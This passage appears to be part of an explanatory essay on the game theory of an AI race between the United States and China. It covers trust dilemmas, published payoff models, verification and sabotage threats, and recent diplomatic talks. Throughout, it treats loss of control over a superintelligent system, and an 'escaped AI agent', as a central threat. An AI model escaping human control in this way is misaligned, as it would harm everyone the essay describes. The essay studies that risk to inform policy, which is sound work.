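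Once p is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent, a lone builder can expect a negative score, so a rival that expects the other to hold back should hold back too, purely out of self-interest. The game is then a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either will leave to chase a hare if he thinks the other will do the same.

A shared danger makes restraint possible, but mistrust can still start a race, even when p is very high. When p is 0.5, a rival that expects the other to build should build as well, because building yields −50 and holding back yields −55. The other's project already exposes both of them to loss of control, so holding back would not remove that danger, and it would give up the chance of winning if the system turns out to obey.

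This last result assumes that two builders are no more dangerous than one. If the race makes both of them hurry, and the chance of losing control rises from 0.5 to more than 0.55, joining becomes the worse choice. For a starting chance of p, the increase needed is 0.1 × (1 − p), which is 8 percentage points when p is 0.2 but only 1 point when p is 0.9. The more dangerous the technology, the smaller the increase in risk that makes joining a mistake, because the winner is less likely to benefit from winning.

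A second project might also lose control of its system. If both rivals finish, and each system has an independent 50 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 75 per cent. When the chances are independent, holding back is better whatever the rival does, as long as p is above 0.1. But two projects that use the same methods may fail for the same reason, and the first system may settle the outcome before the second is finished. Much of the argument about racing depends on how much danger a second builder adds.

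### How much trust restraint needs

A rival is rarely certain what the other will do. Let t be the chance that the other holds back, and suppose again that a second builder adds no danger. Holding back is the better choice when

t > (1 − p) ÷ 10p

If p is 0.5, a 10 per cent chance that the other government will hold back is enough. If p is 0.2, the chance has to be above 40 per cent, and if p is 0.1, above 90 per cent. If p were as low as the AI Impacts survey's median of 10 per cent, which is not an estimate of p, each government would need to be almost sure that the other would hold back.

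The answer also depends on how much a government fears losing. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that defeat was worse than risking nuclear war. They warn, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if they would otherwise fall behind. Compton, by contrast, thought losing to the Nazis was better than risking catastrophe.

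Suppose a government considers losing the race as bad as losing control, and scores both at −100. When p is 0.2, it should hold back only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that its rival will do the same, compared with 40 per cent before, so a smaller doubt is enough to justify building. But if it is certain that the rival will hold back, it still has no reason to build, because it is in no danger of losing.

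### What the published models assume

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, competitors decide how much safety to give up for speed, and the more they give up, the more likely a disaster becomes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main results. Competition leads developers to skimp on safety, especially when they are nearly level, and knowing too much about a rival's progress can make this worse. A developer that learns it is only slightly behind can see that giving up a little more safety might put it ahead.

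Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from what supporters of a race already believe. They accept that the first state to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They then argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous:

- A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the system is ready.
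- A system that could defeat any army would be the worst possible system to lose control of. It would probably also have improved so fast that its developers had little time to find new ways of controlling it.
- The few people in charge of such a system could dominate their own country as well as others.

In their example of a trust dilemma, two states each score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these numbers, each state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. This threshold is low because mutual restraint scores so much higher than racing. If the gap were smaller, a state would need more confidence that its rival would hold back.

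Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. An American government is 90 per cent sure that it can control a superintelligence and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. Building carries a 10 per cent risk and waiting a 20 per cent risk, so it builds. By the same reasoning, it would wait if it thought the chance of China building one was below 10 per cent.

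The bleakest model comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of building, and D what a catastrophe would cost each side. If the loser gets nothing, the first to deploy can expect

(1 − p) × V − p × D − I

The other state's expected payoff is −p × D, since it suffers the same catastrophe. When a state compares the two payoffs, p × D cancels out, so it should deploy first whenever (1 − p) × V is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be.

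Suppose that p is 0.5, building costs 1 and a catastrophe costs 100. Deploying first is better than coming second if the prize is worth more than 2, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 102. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where each side rushes to deploy even though it expects deployment to leave it worse off. If a catastrophe costs 1,000, the region extends to 1,002, but racing still begins at 2.

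Tan's mathematics is correct for a state whose rival is certain to deploy. This is the case in the two right-hand columns of the table, where building is the better choice even when p is 0.5. Tan leaves out the left-hand columns, where the rival holds back, because the model starts with a race already under way and treats the opponent's acceleration as the default. Katzke and Futerman ask whether states should start a race. Tan notes that a 2025 model by researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, also covers the time before a race. In that model, cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first.

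Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster caused by AI, would do little to slow a race unless it changed the payoffs. If everyone only concluded that D was larger, it would cancel out too. This prediction seems too pessimistic, because a disaster could also change what each government expects the other to do, which the model holds fixed.

When a state believes that it is safer than its rival, D no longer cancels out, but in Tan's model this makes the race worse. The state gains an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium" and which equals D multiplied by the difference in safety. In the example above, a state that thinks it is 5 percentage points more likely to keep control gains a premium of 5. This is more than the cost of building, so the state would deploy first even if winning were worth nothing. The premium is the careful-builder claim in mathematical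 form, and the more a state fears a catastrophe, the stronger its reason to race. If both states overrate their own safety, both have this reason.

One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. If the loser received half, neither side would gain by deploying first. In the example, the loser would need about 49.5 per cent for both sides to wait until deployment was worthwhile for them jointly. But a state with a decisive military advantage could break its promise to share, and its rival would know this beforehand. Tan's other remedy requires a developer to post a deposit and forfeit it if the developer deploys a system without independent safety certification. The ideal deposit is twice the loss one side would suffer in a global catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could pay this much, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some deployments.

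Roussel and colleagues include both kinds of outcome in one model. Two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains, and how uncertain everyone is about whether superintelligence is possible. If a catastrophe is bad enough, both states pause. If they fear it less than they fear the rival's victory, both race. In between, both will pause if they trust each other.

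In the fourth outcome, the leading state pauses while the other races. The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and has the most to lose from an accident. The state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. A leader that expects its rival to follow its example could therefore be disappointed, even if it is right about the danger. But Roussel and colleagues find that doubt about whether anyone can build a superintelligence makes pausing easier, because neither side can be sure it would gain anything by racing.

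### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and its rival scores 0. They then revise these scores in three steps.

They first lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because a race adds to several dangers. But this leaves the prisoner's dilemma intact, since a side still gets 4 for racing alone and only 3 for mutual restraint. The game changes only when they lower the lone racer's score to 3 and raise the value of mutual restraint to 5. They say only the order of the scores matters, so their case depends on whether winning is worth less than people think and cooperation is worth more.

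Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give good reasons to doubt that winning an AI race would let a country dominate its rival. Slightly better AI may not be enough, just as a slightly better air force does not guarantee victory. The country might need to be many steps ahead, and a big lead is hard to keep. A rival could steal the model's weights, and they report that AI companies were generally thought to reach only the second or third of five security levels, well short of stopping a determined state. A rival could also sabotage or bomb the data centres. If AI rapidly improved itself, one country might pull far ahead anyway, but that is also when it would be most likely to lose control of its AI.

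They also argue that racing hurts safety research. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose most of their value if competition keeps developers from stopping when a system fails. Researchers do learn more from advanced systems than from weak ones, as a supporter of racing could point out, but a slower developer would eventually have the same systems and more time to study each of them. And some of the work, such as passing laws and negotiating with rivals, does not speed up when AI development does.

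Rendall and colleagues emphasise the danger of war. A race could lead states to hand more military decisions to AI, perhaps including decisions about nuclear weapons, which would leave less time to correct a mistake in a crisis. Neither side could count AI capabilities as it counts missiles, so both might go to war expecting to win. Because Taiwan makes many of the world's advanced chips, a race would also make a crisis there more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over software that still looked harmless, but they think an obvious surge in the rival's AI capabilities could change that.

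The risk of war matters in the two-player game too. When p is 0.5, joining the race stops being worthwhile if it adds more than 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster as bad as losing control. That disaster could be a nuclear war, so joining may not be worthwhile even if the race has no effect on alignment.

In a 2023 essay for Time, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts compared AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person considers sprinting because a neighbour might sprint first, and less carefully. This is the same reasoning as the careful-builder claim. The person may be right that the neighbour would be less careful, but the ice may still break under either of them.

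These arguments leave open what a state should do if its rival will race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case. They consider it unrealistic because a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. They therefore disagree with Tan mainly about whether the rival could still choose not to race. The papers against racing are not fully independent of one another. Leonard Dung is an author of three of them, and two of his co-authors on the paper led by Roussel are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

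### Two governments that disagree about the danger

Each government acts on its own estimate of p, and these estimates may differ widely. Suppose one government puts p at 0.5 and the other at 0.05. The second will build whatever the first does. The first knows this and will build too, unless it thinks a second project would add too much danger. One confident government is therefore enough to start a race that the other thinks has a 50% chance of ending in disaster.

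Both governments have to be worried, and each has to know that the other is. A Chinese official who has heard President Trump call the alarm about AI a "hoax" may reasonably conclude that Washington thinks the risk is low, whatever American experts believe.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising. They cite open letters from researchers and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. These are evidence of what researchers and the public think, and both can put pressure on a government. But the model is about what governments believe, and an American poll doesn't measure opinion in Beijing.

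### Checking on a rival

Even if two governments agree about the danger, each needs a way to tell whether the other is keeping its word. Katzke and Futerman think that checks far from perfect could be enough, because a state in a trust dilemma wants to cheat only if it thinks the other is cheating. The two-player game supports this claim when p is high. If p is 0.5, a check that left each side only 20 per cent sure that the other was complying would be good enough, but if p is 0.1, the same check would be nearly useless.

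Arms control has often failed because a check that reveals enough to prove compliance can also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on research suggesting that this problem is smallest when inspectors can easily tell a weapon from civilian technology and when countries do not already depend on the weapon. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need enormous data centres that other countries could see being built, and because nobody would depend on a system that did not yet exist.

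The first condition is the more doubtful. The companies closest to superintelligence also sell AI to the public, and they can use the same data centres to develop new models and serve customers. An inspector could confirm that a building was full of AI chips without learning whether the next model trained there would exceed an agreed limit. Better algorithms would make inspection harder, since developers might eventually need much less hardware. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect it to weaken any limit that depends on finding large data centres.

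Monitoring can also cause trouble late in a race. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm both sides while neither is close to finishing, because the leader can see that it has time to work on safety. But once the trailing side learns that the other is about to finish, it may rush out an unsafe system. Monitoring should therefore start early, and the two sides need to agree in advance on what will happen when one gets close.

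Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states rely on threats instead of trust, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Each state would threaten to sabotage any rival project aimed at superintelligence, first with covert action and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. A credible threat would make building alone much less attractive, even to a government with a low estimate of p. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if projects became secure against cyberattacks, only missiles would be left, and a government might fire them at a data centre because of a false report. They are unsure whether the threats or a race would be more likely to end in nuclear war.

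Sharing safety methods requires much less agreement. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about its coded locks for nuclear weapons. The Americans could want Soviet weapons to be secure without trusting the Soviet government. Similarly, no state benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a state that found a reliable alignment method would have good reason to give it away. It would have to be careful about methods that also made the rival's AI more useful to the rival's army. The larger difficulty is that nobody has a reliable alignment method yet.

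### Washington and Beijing

Whether restraint is still possible depends partly on whether China is already racing. Supporters of an American race can point to Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan in September 2025 for reaching superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited this as evidence that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

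Alibaba, a large Chinese company, plans to build superintelligence, but this doesn't show that the Chinese government has decided to get there first whatever the consequences. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw few signs of a race between governments. States were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models had public weights that a rival could download. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if it believed it was racing China for survival.

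This evidence has limits. A government could hide a secret project, and one that was not racing in 2025 could have started since.

The United States and China have at least begun to talk. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*).

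Regular talks could help each government learn how seriously the other takes loss of control. An incident channel could also stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. But the channel would carry only what each government chose to report, so it could not confirm that either was showing restraint. The difference in names may mean that the two sides have not yet agreed on what they are discussing, though Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term "super intelligence".
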